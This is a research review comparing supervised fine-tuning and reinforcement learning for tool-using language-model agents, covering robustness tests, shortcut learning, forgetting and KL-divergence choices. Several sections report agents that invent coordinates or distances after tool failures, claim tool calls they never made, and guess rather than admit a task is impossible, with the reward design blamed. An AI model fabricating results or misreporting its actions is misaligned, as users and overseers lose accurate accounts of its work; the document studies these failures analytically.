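The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. One copy was trained for 800 steps with SFT, and another for 280 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares the scores of several attempts (eight here) at the same question. The GRPO copy received basic error codes whenever its own calls failed during training, so the two agents were trained on different situations as well as with different losses.

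Lv and colleagues call the original setting the closed environment. Its test questions resemble the training questions, the tools stay the same and nothing fails. They then changed the queries, tools or feedback in more than a dozen ways, and four of these tests matter most here.

The Semantic Trap keeps a familiar tool's name but changes its description. For example, the tool that used to return adult ticket prices now calculates only a service fee, and a new tool with an unfamiliar name returns the prices. An agent that reads the descriptions will switch to the new tool.

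Tool Redirection is the retired-tool problem from the map example, in which the error message names a replacement.

Logic Inversion changes the order in which the agent must collect facts. In training, the tools lead from a name to coordinates, from coordinates to a telephone number, and from a telephone number back to a name. The test reverses these links, so a tool leads from a name to a telephone number. The descriptions in the prompt give the new order.

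In the Fatal Error test, a tool the agent needs stops working and nothing can replace it, so the agent should report that it cannot answer. A separate language model judged whether it did.

### What the reported drops measure

Lv and colleagues report the first three tests as changes in accuracy in their main results table. For the starting model, the changes are −29.8 on the Semantic Trap, −8.5 on Tool Redirection and −8.5 on Logic Inversion. After 200 steps of SFT they are −67.7, −48.2 and −39.9, and after 800 steps they are −50.4, −45.3 and −28.0.

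The appendices show that, for at least the first and third tests, these numbers are percentages of the accuracy that the same model reached in the closed environment, although they look like percentage points. After 200 steps, the agent answered 65.6% of questions correctly in the closed environment and 21.1% in the Semantic Trap. That is a drop of 44.5 percentage points, or about 68% of its original accuracy. The starting model fell from 29.3% to 20.6%. The two models therefore did almost equally well in the trap, although the fine-tuned one looks far worse in the main table.

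The main table also doesn't fully match the appendices. Its figures for Logic Inversion are the same as those for a different test, in which the agent moved from map questions to medical registration. In the appendix on Logic Inversion, accuracy fell by 74% after 200 steps and by 52% after 800. The table's figures for Tool Redirection match none of the detailed results, where the fall after 200 steps is 14%, 32% or 55%, depending on which tool fails. The figures for the Semantic Trap are correct but cover only the ticket-price tool. With the other two tools tested, accuracy fell by 22% and 51% after 200 steps.

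The absolute accuracies in the appendices are a better guide. The table below uses the ticket-price tool's results for the Semantic Trap and Tool Redirection.

| Correct answers | Starting model | SFT, 200 steps | SFT, 800 steps | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed environment | 29.3% | 65.6% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Semantic Trap | 20.6% | 21.1% | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| Tool Redirection | 23.2% | 29.7% | 48.9% | 88.5% |
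| Logic Inversion | 20.2% | 16.9% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

After 800 steps of SFT, the agent did better than the starting model on every row, although it lost a larger share of its closed-environment accuracy. In these rows the agent was weakest early in SFT, although Lv and colleagues write that robustness declines as training goes on. Its accuracy on Logic Inversion was lowest after 400 steps, at 13.4%.

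Refusals, by contrast, nearly disappeared and did not return with further training. The starting model refused to answer in 12.2% of the Fatal Error cases, while the fine-tuned agent refused in 0.3% after 200 steps and 0.2% after 800.

### Ignoring corrections

Accuracy is a blunt measure of grounding, because many of the 880 questions don't need the tool that fails. Lv and colleagues also scored how quickly an agent abandons a call that no longer works. If the agent makes the old call n times, its score is

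exp(−(n − 1))

An agent that changes its call after the first error scores 1, and one that changes it after the second scores 0.37. The formula never gives zero, so the zeros in the results presumably mean that the agent never corrected its call. The table shows the range of scores across three tools, with the SFT agent at 800 steps.

| Feedback after the failed call | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
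|---|---|---|---|
| Names a replacement tool | 0.72–1.00 | 0.12–0.32 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gives a new parameter value | 0.65–1.00 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.86–1.00 |
| Reports only that the tool is unavailable | 0.33–0.80 | 0.01–0.21 | 0.15–0.52 |

The starting model usually followed a correction immediately. After SFT, the agent rarely did, even though it answered nearly three times as many ordinary questions correctly. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations taught the agent to use the tools but weakened its ability to follow corrections. This is the study's strongest evidence for critics' view that SFT can make an agent act without regard to the state of its task.

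Clean demonstrations could produce this result without any averaging, because an agent trained on them can copy its plan without raising its loss. We cannot tell from the scores whether the agent learned to copy the plan or never learned what to do after an error, because in either case it would continue as if the error had not happened.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) supports the idea that it matters when demonstrations leave out error states. It fine-tuned small agents that analyse satellite images, either on flawless expert runs or on successful runs that included failed attempts and recoveries. Both kinds of data improved the agents' tool use, but the runs with recoveries reduced errors further and led to more completed tasks. However, a different teacher produced the runs with recoveries, so the recoveries may not explain the whole difference.

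The transcripts are less clear-cut than the scores. Lv and colleagues believe that SFT agents mistake corrective messages for success, which fits the agent that reported a distance of 10343.2. But the agent that met the "mode 3" error reported the change correctly before taking an unrelated action, and in two other transcripts, what the agent writes similarly doesn't match what it does.

In one example, the researchers had slightly renamed the coordinate search tool. The SFT agent called it by the old name and got an error. It wrote that the search had returned an error and that it would go directly to the distance tool with "the known parameters". It then called the distance tool as if the search had worked, giving a latitude and longitude for the second place that appear nowhere earlier in the transcript.

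The other transcript comes from a test that changed the discount on adult tickets. The ticket tool returned half of the original price in training and a tenth in the test. The tool gave a discounted price of 18.8, and the user wanted the original. The agent stated the new rate correctly but wrote that 18.8 / 0.1 = 94.0, when the right answer is 188. The researchers attribute the error to the old adult rate of 0.5, but that would have given 37.6. Dividing by 0.2, the training rate for child tickets, gives 94.

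The same agent also claimed to have used a tool when it had not. When asked "What is the adname for?", with the place name missing, it made no tool call but replied that it had retrieved the district, which it gave as "adname".

These replies are fluent and specific, and a reader who saw only the final sentence could easily accept them. They also differ from the generic advice that critics of SFT describe, because an agent that invents coordinates to several decimal places is not hedging between possible situations.

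### Familiar names as a shortcut

The Semantic Trap gives better evidence about the cause because it makes a tool's name conflict with its description. In training, the name always predicted the right tool, so an agent didn't need to read the description. The starting model called the forbidden ticket tool 1.6% of the time. That rate rose to 37.9% after 200 steps of SFT and was 23.4% after 800 steps. The agent trained with reinforcement learning called the tool 4.8% of the time.

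This is shortcut learning, as with the driving model that relied on the brake light. Averaging the demonstrated responses would not explain why the agent prefers one familiar tool name even when the description forbids using that tool. The shortcut isn't limited to SFT, since Lv and colleagues report cases where both agents called the old tool. In one case, the description stated that the distance tool now returned a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai for testing connections. The agent mentioned this in its reply, but still called the tool and gave the result as its answer.

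*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) found the same shortcut in other environments. It renamed some of the available actions, then compared untrained agents with agents fine-tuned on recorded runs. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, "click" became "press". The environment listed the valid actions, but a fine-tuned agent kept writing "click". In ALFWorld, "go to" became "navigate to", and the agent kept using the old command even after several messages that it was invalid. Untrained agents almost never used the old names, so the fine-tuned agents had learned them from their demonstrations.

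The Logic Inversion results are harder to classify. The agent kept 48.2% of its closed-environment accuracy after 800 steps of SFT, and 47.8% after reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues found that both agents often assumed the tool order from training even though the prompt described the new one, which suggests a shortcut based on the usual sequence of actions. But the starting model, which had never seen the training sequence, also lost almost a third of its accuracy, so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself.

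### An agent that notices the error and invents an answer

Reinforcement learning made the agent much better at following explicit corrections, but it did not make the agent honest when a task was impossible. In a Fatal Error transcript, the agent wrote that the distance tool seemed unavailable. It offered to assume a distance "for the sake of this exercise" and, with no basis for the number, submitted 10000.0 as the final answer.

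Other transcripts from the same agent are mixed. In another Fatal Error case, it correctly replied that it could not calculate the distance with the available tools. But when a user asked for the distance to a point whose latitude was missing, the agent copied the first point's latitude and called the tool. The call succeeded, and the agent reported 8312.0 metres, which was the distance to a point the user had not specified.

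Lv and colleagues blame the reward. Training used only answerable questions. Correctness has a weight of 0.8 and format 0.2, so a well-formatted guess with probability c of being correct has an expected reward of 0.8c + 0.2, while a well-formatted refusal gets 0.2. The guess has a higher expected reward if it has any chance of being right and the same if it has none, so training would not teach the agent that an invented distance is worse than no answer.

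The researchers say the SFT agent does not notice the error, while the other agent recognises it and still prefers to finish the task. The paper does not report how often each agent acknowledged an error. The SFT agent that mentioned the failed coordinate search before inventing coordinates behaved much like the agent that assumed 10,000 metres. The distinction may hold on average, but the transcripts show that SFT agents can also acknowledge an error and fabricate what they need.

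Reinforcement learning also helped less when the feedback was vague. When the feedback was only that a tool was unavailable, the agent had to find another one. With the ticket-price tool, its score for changing course fell from 0.38 after 80 training steps to 0.15, compared with 0.58 for the starting model. When a tool returned nothing, the agent kept 55% to 76% of its closed-environment accuracy, nearly the same as the SFT agent's 56% to 76%.

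Both forms of training can thus weaken an agent's response to a failure it rarely had to handle during training. If forward KL were the main cause, we would expect reinforcement learning to preserve the skill better than it did.

To check whether their results depended on the simulated tools, Lv and colleagues replaced the distance tool with a real driving-distance service, retrained both agents on its responses and repeated many of the tests. The overall pattern was the same. SFT agents still failed to follow redirections, both agents struggled with empty responses, and neither refused often enough.

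OpenAgent cannot show whether either agent averages different good responses. Each training question had one demonstrated chain of calls, so the researchers did not vary the number of good responses to a situation or look for outputs that lay between them. They also tested the agents with greedy decoding, which hides how the model divided its probability among the alternatives. The visible failures are mostly familiar actions reused in the wrong state, along with invented facts that let the plan continue.

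### Web agents that predict experts better and perform worse

In *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) asked whether an agent that predicts its demonstrators better also completes more tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on successful runs by two larger models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large 2. Their full dataset contains 32,000 runs and 140 million tokens. The tasks came from WorkArena, which covers office work such as filling in forms on a business website. The researchers also tested the agents on MiniWoB, a set of simpler browser tasks.

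At each step, the agent received its goal, a text version of the current page and any error from its previous action. It could reason in writing before acting. The researchers varied the learning rate and trained each version twice. During training, they tracked how much probability the model gave to expert runs and how many tasks it completed.

When the test used new versions of tasks from the training set, the learning rate that gave the worst predictions of expert behaviour produced the best agent. On entirely new tasks, agents trained at different learning rates ended with similar predictions but very different success rates. One agent lost most of its ability to do tasks on either benchmark, although its predictions of expert behaviour were neither the best nor the worst.

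The de Haan driving study found a similar mismatch between prediction and performance. For language-model agents, this means that a lower SFT loss does not reliably indicate a better agent. Averaging also does not easily explain the mismatch. A model that blends the demonstrated responses puts probability on actions that no expert took, which should make the expert runs less probable. A model that predicts experts better but performs worse is therefore unlikely to have failed because it blends more.

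Caccia and colleagues looked closely at one training run. The agent did best after 5,120 examples and much worse after 10,240 and 15,360. In a task that required switching to another user account, both later versions always began with "click(a324)", where "a324" identifies a button or link on a page. The prompt contained this exact action as an example of how to write a click. After 10,240 examples, the agent completed only one task, which mainly involved reading an answer off the page.

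The click looks like an executable instruction, but the agent copied it from the wrong part of its input. The agent took a shortcut rather than averaging over expert actions, and the step lost all grounding because the right element depends on the page.

The later versions had also nearly stopped reasoning before they acted. Caccia and colleagues suggest that the decline comes partly from forgetting abilities the model learned in pretraining, and partly from training only on situations the experts reached, but they did not test the two explanations separately. Training only on demonstrations with written reasoning, however, raised the success rate by nearly 15% over the original model and by almost 5% over the next best dataset. The study is good evidence of poor generalisation, with shortcut learning in at least one task.

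### Knowing the right action and taking it

An agent might understand its situation and still choose an action that does not follow from that understanding. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in a simple game. The agent repeatedly presses one of several coloured buttons. Each button gives random rewards with its own average, which the agent can learn only by pressing it. To do well, it must try enough buttons to find a good one without wasting too many presses on bad ones.

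A standard algorithm for the game is UCB (upper confidence bound). It scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus, which is larger for buttons the player has pressed less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 steps and counted the model's reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest score. They then checked whether the model pressed that button or the "greedy" one, the highest-scoring button it had already tried.

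| Share of all steps | Greedy button | Best button | Another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper reports correct reasoning in 87% of steps, although the top row adds up to about 90%. When its reasoning was correct, the model pressed the greedy button about 64% of the time and the best one only 24%. It often calculated that an untried button was the best choice and then pressed a familiar one.

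Schmied and colleagues also gave the models histories of random presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. Gemma 2 2B chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. They compare the small model's behaviour to the copycat problem in behaviour cloning and suggest that it may come from supervised pretraining or from the limited abilities of small models.

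This gap is sometimes relevant to claims about SFT, but the researchers measured it before any training on the game, so it cannot show what learning from demonstrations does. They also fine-tuned models on demonstrations, using 32,000 recorded games played by the UCB algorithm, some with written reasoning and some without. Models trained on either kind of data performed about as well as UCB itself, which goes against the critics.

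Reinforcement learning also helped Gemma 2 2B try more buttons and lose less reward through poor choices, but the model still explored worse than standard bandit algorithms. When the history contained at most ten repetitions of a button, training cut the model's use of the most frequent button from 70% to 35%. When the history contained many repetitions, the model still strongly favored the most frequent button.

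SFT's success here makes sense because UCB recalculates its scores after every reward, so its next press depends on what has just happened. A model that ignored the rewards could not predict these presses well, and the SFT loss would penalise it throughout training. In the OpenAgent demonstrations, by contrast, ignoring whether a call had succeeded would not raise a model's loss. The button game is much simpler than a tool-using task, but it shows that SFT can produce actions that depend on feedback.

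The original gap arises mainly because the model fails to explore and to act on correct reasoning, while the frequency habit resembles a shortcut. Neither result shows averaging, because the model presses one button at a time and the researchers did not compare its choices with a varied set of demonstrations.

### When text and movement come apart

Words and actions are easier to separate in robots, because many robots produce both. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction, writes a short plan or explanation, and then outputs a movement. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a model by SFT on demonstrations of household tasks in a simulator. An AI model had divided each demonstration into steps and written a plan for each, and the researchers checked these labels. Training weighted the text and movement losses equally.

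On tasks from the training set, the plans were always correct, and most failures came from the part of the model that generated movements. In one example, the robot made a fluent, correct plan, grounded in the scene, to pick up a can of soup, but then picked up the cream cheese.

To reduce such failures, the researchers sampled ten possible movement sequences for a plan and simulated what each would do. Another model then checked whether the outcome matched the plan, and the robot executed the first sequence that passed. This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%. On new combinations of familiar steps, it outperformed the competing methods by up to 15%. Checking more candidates generally helped, but could not help if none was right.

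This improvement suggests that the model did not always average the demonstrated movements. If it had, its ten samples would have been similar, and choosing among them would have achieved little. Instead, the samples often included a correct movement. Wu and colleagues suggest that movements became more varied as the training data grew, which made a sampled movement more likely to depart from the plan. This resembles covering many behaviours and then picking the wrong one for the situation.

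Most of the results point to poor generalisation. Even with the checking step, success fell to 45% when the researchers changed the background and camera angle, which had varied little in the demonstrations. Some errors came from shortcuts, which are accidental associations between words and objects. The researchers did not test whether any of the agent's movements fell between two demonstrated ones.

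*Say the Same, Act Differently* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the reverse problem in Alpamayo, a driving model whose text was repetitive while its actions varied. Alpamayo writes a reason for its next manoeuvre and plans the car's path for the following 6.4 seconds. Across 1,181 ordinary driving clips, it produced only 258 different explanations. For 36.9% of the clips, the same explanation also appeared with the opposite outcome, with the car stopping in one case and continuing to move in another.

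The most common explanation, keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips. The planned paths in those clips ranged from 10 to 208 metres long, which correspond to average speeds of about 6 to 117 kilometres per hour.

The text still carried some information about the action. Feng and colleagues gave each explanation, without the video, to a separate language model and asked whether the car would stop. The model was right for 84.3% of the clips, while always answering "no" would have been right for 75.5%. The planned path ended in a stop in 63.6% of the clips where the model predicted one and in 5.8% of the others.

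Like the stock advice in the criticism of SFT, these explanations repeat the same sentence across many different situations. But "keep your distance" may be correct both in a traffic jam and on a motorway, and the planned path can depend on details that the sentence leaves out. The result shows that the text is less specific than the action. It does not show averaging or a shortcut, and is not necessarily a failure to generalise. To find out whether training made the text more generic, we would have to compare the model's explanations with those in its demonstrations for similar scenes.

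## Whether the loss function or the training data is responsible

In the OpenAgent experiments, the agent trained with reinforcement learning followed explicit corrections that the SFT agent ignored. This does not show that the SFT loss caused the difference, because the two methods differ in at least two ways. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises a reverse KL divergence, while SFT minimises a forward one. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on text it generates itself, whereas SFT uses text from demonstrators.

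### Separating the divergence from the data

Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, separate these differences in distillation from a teacher model to a student. They start from the divergence between whole responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the divergence into a sum over tokens. With q for the teacher, p for the student and s for the text so far,

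KL(q || p) = Σ E[KL(q(· | s) || p(· | s))], where the teacher writes s

KL(p || q) = Σ E[KL(p(· | s) || q(· | s))], where the student writes s

For whole responses, the direction of the divergence determines whose text the average covers. At a single token, a developer can choose the direction and the source of the text separately, which gives four methods.

| Who writes the text so far | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
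|---|---|---|
| Teacher | SFT | Similar to offline reinforcement learning |
| Student | Similar to DAgger | On-policy distillation |

Ordinary SFT trains the student on one token sampled from the teacher at each position, rather than on all the teacher's probabilities. Offline reinforcement learning improves a policy using only recorded experience. In DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm from Ross and colleagues, the learner acts and an expert labels the situations it reaches. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the tokens the student writes.

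The gradients show what each direction does at a given point in the text. In forward KL, only the term with log p depends on the student, so

∇KL(q || p) = −Σ q(y) ∇log p(y)

This is the gradient of the SFT loss, averaged over the teacher's possible next tokens. In reverse KL, the student's probabilities appear both as weights and inside the logarithm:

∇KL(p || q) = Σ [log p(y) − log q(y)] ∇p(y) + Σ p(y) ∇log p(y)

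The second sum equals Σ ∇p(y), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), what remains is

∇KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) [log p(y) − log q(y)] ∇log p(y)

This has the form of a reinforcement-learning update in which the student samples a token and receives the reward log q(y) − log p(y).

Suppose the coordinate search has failed. The teacher starts its reply with "Call" 60% of the time and "Ask" 40%, while the student starts with "Call" 90% of the time and "Ask" 10%. "Ask" then has a reward of 1.39 and "Call" a reward of −0.41. Forward KL pushes up the score for "Ask" with strength 0.30 and reverse KL with strength 0.16, so both move the student toward the teacher.

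The source of the training text matters when the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, such as writing "Coordinates retrieved" after a tool error. The student can learn what to do next by training on its own text, provided that the tool also fails during training, but not by training on the teacher's text, whichever divergence the developer chooses.

### Experiments that vary one factor at a time

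Zhao and colleagues compared the four methods on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters as teachers and one with 0.6 billion as the student. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with the 4-billion-parameter teacher and training responses of up to 4,096 tokens.

| Text and divergence | Accuracy | Solved at least once in three tries | Average length in tokens |
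|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 42.1% | 57.1% | 6,257 |
| Teacher's text, reverse KL | 43.5% | 56.1% | 7,951 |
| Student's text, forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| Student's text, reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

Here, switching to the student's text raised accuracy by about 4 points, and switching to reverse KL by about 1. The choice of divergence mattered more when training covered only the first 128 tokens, with reverse KL 8.3 points ahead on the student's text and 3.6 ahead on the teacher's. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teachers and lengths, reverse KL added 2.45 points and the student's text added 1.80.

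Critics of SFT would predict the advantage of reverse KL if forward KL made the student blend the teacher's solutions. But reverse KL did not consistently increase the number of problems the student solved at least once. In long training it also drove the student's entropy close to zero, and responses often ran to the 8,192-token limit. A student that concentrated on the teacher's most likely tokens could show the same pattern even if it had never blended solutions. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, the student trained with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%.

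Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. They used an 8-billion-parameter teacher to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama student on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning. The best average accuracy was 72% when the student trained on its own text and 73% when it trained on the teacher's. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% in every configuration, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was much more sensitive to the learning rate.

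The two studies therefore disagree about which divergence gives better accuracy. Their learning rates may partly explain this, since the lowest rate Piskorz and colleagues used was 20 times Zhao and colleagues' rate. The models, tasks and number of updates also differed. Neither study supports a general rule that forward KL makes a model worse at its task.

Piskorz and colleagues found one consistent benefit of training on the student's own text, which was better performance on harder versions of the arithmetic task under both divergences. This advantage did not reliably last through later reinforcement learning. The result supports the idea that a model handles unfamiliar problems better after training on text it wrote itself, but the tasks had no tools or observations, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would respond to an error message.

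### Forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning

Much of the evidence that on-policy data (data the model itself produces during training) matters comes from studies of forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured how much their performance dropped on others. The training task was instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, and the other tests also included mathematics and two measures of safety.

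For SFT, the researchers generated demonstrations with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, as Lv and colleagues did. The table gives results for the larger model in each family, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
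| Llama, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means that the model improved slightly on the other tests. SFT gained more on instructions but forgot more in every row.

This seems to contradict the usual account, in which forward KL preserves every mode and reverse KL drops some. Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in a simulation with bell curves, where one peak stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. A model with a single bell curve lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL, and 0.70 under reverse KL, when it learned most of the new one. A model with two curves lost 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old peak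 largely intact by moving the second curve. The forward-KL data came only from the new task, so the model had no training signal for keeping its old behaviour and lost coverage of it rather than blending old and new.

Researchers removed components of reinforcement learning one at a time to find out which one protects old skills. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that does not compare attempts with each other, learned less than those trained with GRPO but usually retained old skills about as well.

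The most informative test kept the SFT loss and changed the data. The researchers trained each Qwen model on correct responses that it had generated at the start of each pass through the prompts. These models matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Models still forgot a lot when all the responses were generated before training, so limiting forgetting required new responses as the model changed.

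Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, reached a similar conclusion by training dozens of models with different settings. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while barely changing performance on earlier tasks. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but reduced performance on earlier ones much more.

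They also tested whether the benefit came from on-policy data or from negative examples, the incorrect responses that training makes less likely. On the science questions, a method that sampled responses from the current model and trained only on the correct ones behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, which learns from correct and incorrect responses written by other models, behaved more like SFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a matching result for training models to give shorter answers. With the same filter for correctness and length, training on fresh responses preserved accuracy, while training on a fixed set reduced it substantially.

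Shenfeld and colleagues argue that forgetting depends mainly on how far the model moves from where it started. They measured this as the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one on the new task, which differs from the divergence between demonstrations and model in the SFT loss. A curve based on their measure explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. However, Chen and colleagues found that the relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

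In the image experiment, a network had to label a handwritten digit with any digit of the same parity, so "4" was a correct label for a picture of an 8. SFT on arbitrary correct labels made the network forget more than reinforcement learning did. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct labels that were closest to the network's original predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Both SFT runs used the same loss, so the difference in forgetting between them came from the labels.

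### How much forgetting comes from the training settings

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, challenge the view that SFT needs on-policy data to avoid forgetting. They repeated some of the earlier experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). In a tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B, these settings lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on earlier abilities. They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, which trained Llama on general knowledge. One SFT setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

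Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, for SFT on the model's own initial responses, and found that it reduced forgetting but also the gain. Joshi and colleagues showed that this trade-off can be avoided. Their results agree with those of Piskorz and colleagues, whose models lost at most 1.3 points on other tasks at the lower learning rate and 11.2 to 14.0 at the higher one. Piskorz and colleagues found only modest differences between on-policy and off-policy data. Joshi and colleagues, however, found that an on-policy form of self-distillation worked over a wider range of settings. It could still cause severe forgetting if they tuned it only for the new task.

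On-policy data thus seems to make forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't necessary. Neither conclusion suggests that forward KL is especially responsible for forgetting, because training with it can cause a lot of forgetting or almost none.

Forgetting is also different from ungrounded action, and either could occur without the other. A model forgets when it loses an ability it had before training, which these studies measured with benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety. An agent could keep all those scores and still treat a failed search as a success.

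Forgetting and poor grounding can overlap when the lost ability is one that grounding requires. Lv and colleagues' starting model usually followed a correction immediately, and fine-tuning on clean demonstrations weakened that behavior. Researchers would have to add state-swap tests to their forgetting benchmarks to learn whether gentler fine-tuning settings or on-policy data would have preserved it.

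### Training on another model's outputs

The source of a model's training text can affect its test performance even when the text is unrelated to the test. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' replies to ordinary chat requests, a practice they call off-model SFT. The models mostly kept their scores on instruction following and multiple-choice knowledge questions, but some became much worse at math problems that require long reasoning.

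A weak teacher cannot explain all of the damage, because Qwen models also got worse after training on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger models. The surprisingness of the teacher's text to the student does not explain the damage alone either, because lists of three-digit numbers from another model were more surprising than that model's chat replies but did much less harm.

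The researchers tentatively concluded that the student adopts an unfamiliar style of reasoning and uses it badly. After training on replies from a small Llama model, for example, Qwen models stopped using their usual mathematical formatting. A small amount of further SFT with the same loss function, this time on the student's own earlier chat replies, usually restored most of its performance, even though those replies were unrelated to the mathematics tests.

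In another test, the researchers trained a student on an equal mixture of its own replies and the teacher's, with a different mode label in the system prompt for each. The student's mathematics scores fell only when the prompt contained the label for the teacher's replies. The student had learned when to use each style, so the damage was not a general loss of ability.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that forward KL averages over different contexts. A student that averaged its own style with the teacher's would have been worse under both labels. But the separation did not always appear. When the researchers updated all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a small added set, the model got worse in both modes. They suggest the student may have had trouble telling its own replies from those of a smaller model in the same family.

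*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a mathematical example of how style can interfere with ability, using a simple classifier in which several outputs count as the same correct answer. If the demonstrations use one of those outputs more often than the others, SFT learns that preference. This can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task, so the model can forget that task even when every demonstration is correct. In an idealised version of this setup, reinforcement learning avoids the problem because it rewards all the correct outputs equally.

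### Changing only the demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct defence of SFT in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, where they kept its loss and changed the training examples. One of their two tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on small puzzles with one box, where the commands were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". At test time, the prompt might instead tell the model to use the numbers 1 to 4.

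After ordinary SFT, Qwen solved 98% of the familiar puzzles but none of those with numbered commands. To see why, the researchers built a "fake" version in which they prompted the model to use numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the new instructions. The commands had never changed during training, so a model could ignore their description without raising its loss.

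Lin and colleagues then made two changes to the data. The first replaced the four commands with randomly chosen words in each example and stated in the prompt what each word meant. The second added written reasoning before the answer. The table shows Qwen's success rates.

| Training data or method | Familiar puzzles | Numbered commands | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
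| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 93% |
| SFT, varied commands | 91% | 89% | 9% | 0% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% | 3% |
| SFT, both changes | 100% | 98% | 40% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 10% | 0% |

Varied commands made the model read the instructions but did not help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with those, and combining the two did best on every test in the table.

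In the second task, a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Face cards always counted as 10 in training and as 5 in one of the tests. Llama's success rate on that test was 0% after ordinary SFT, 64% with varied card values, 93% with both changes and 87% after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning still did better when Llama had to use five cards, with 37% against 23%.

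These results do not show that demonstrations can replace reinforcement learning altogether. The written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct solutions. The reinforcement-learning baseline was also weak in places, solving only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles with Llama. They chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the same tests they reported. They also studied only two tasks.

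The experiment with varied commands does not depend on the written reasoning. It resembles a state-swap test because the correct output changed with the prompt, and the model trained with SFT either ignored the change or responded to it, depending on the data. However, the experiment tested changes in the instructions, not unexpected observations partway through a task. For a tool-using agent, the analogous data would include successful and failed calls that require different next steps.

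### States that ideal demonstrations leave out

Even varied demonstrations cannot teach a model what to do in situations that none of them contain. Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* how serious this limitation can be when a model needs to backtrack, or return from a dead end and try another route.

This setup treats reasoning as a search through a graph. A path leads to a fork with W branches, each of which has K stages and ends at a leaf. Each stage has L parallel edges, and a single edge connects each stage to the next. The state is the edge the model just crossed and the direction it was going. Before fine-tuning, the model is equally likely to take any available next edge, including the one it just crossed.

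SFT then trains the model on the shortest paths to the leaves. These paths only go forward, so they contain no state in which the model is retreating. Because each state has its own adjustable scores, the gradient of the SFT loss for action a in state s is

d(s) × [p(a | s) − q(a | s)]

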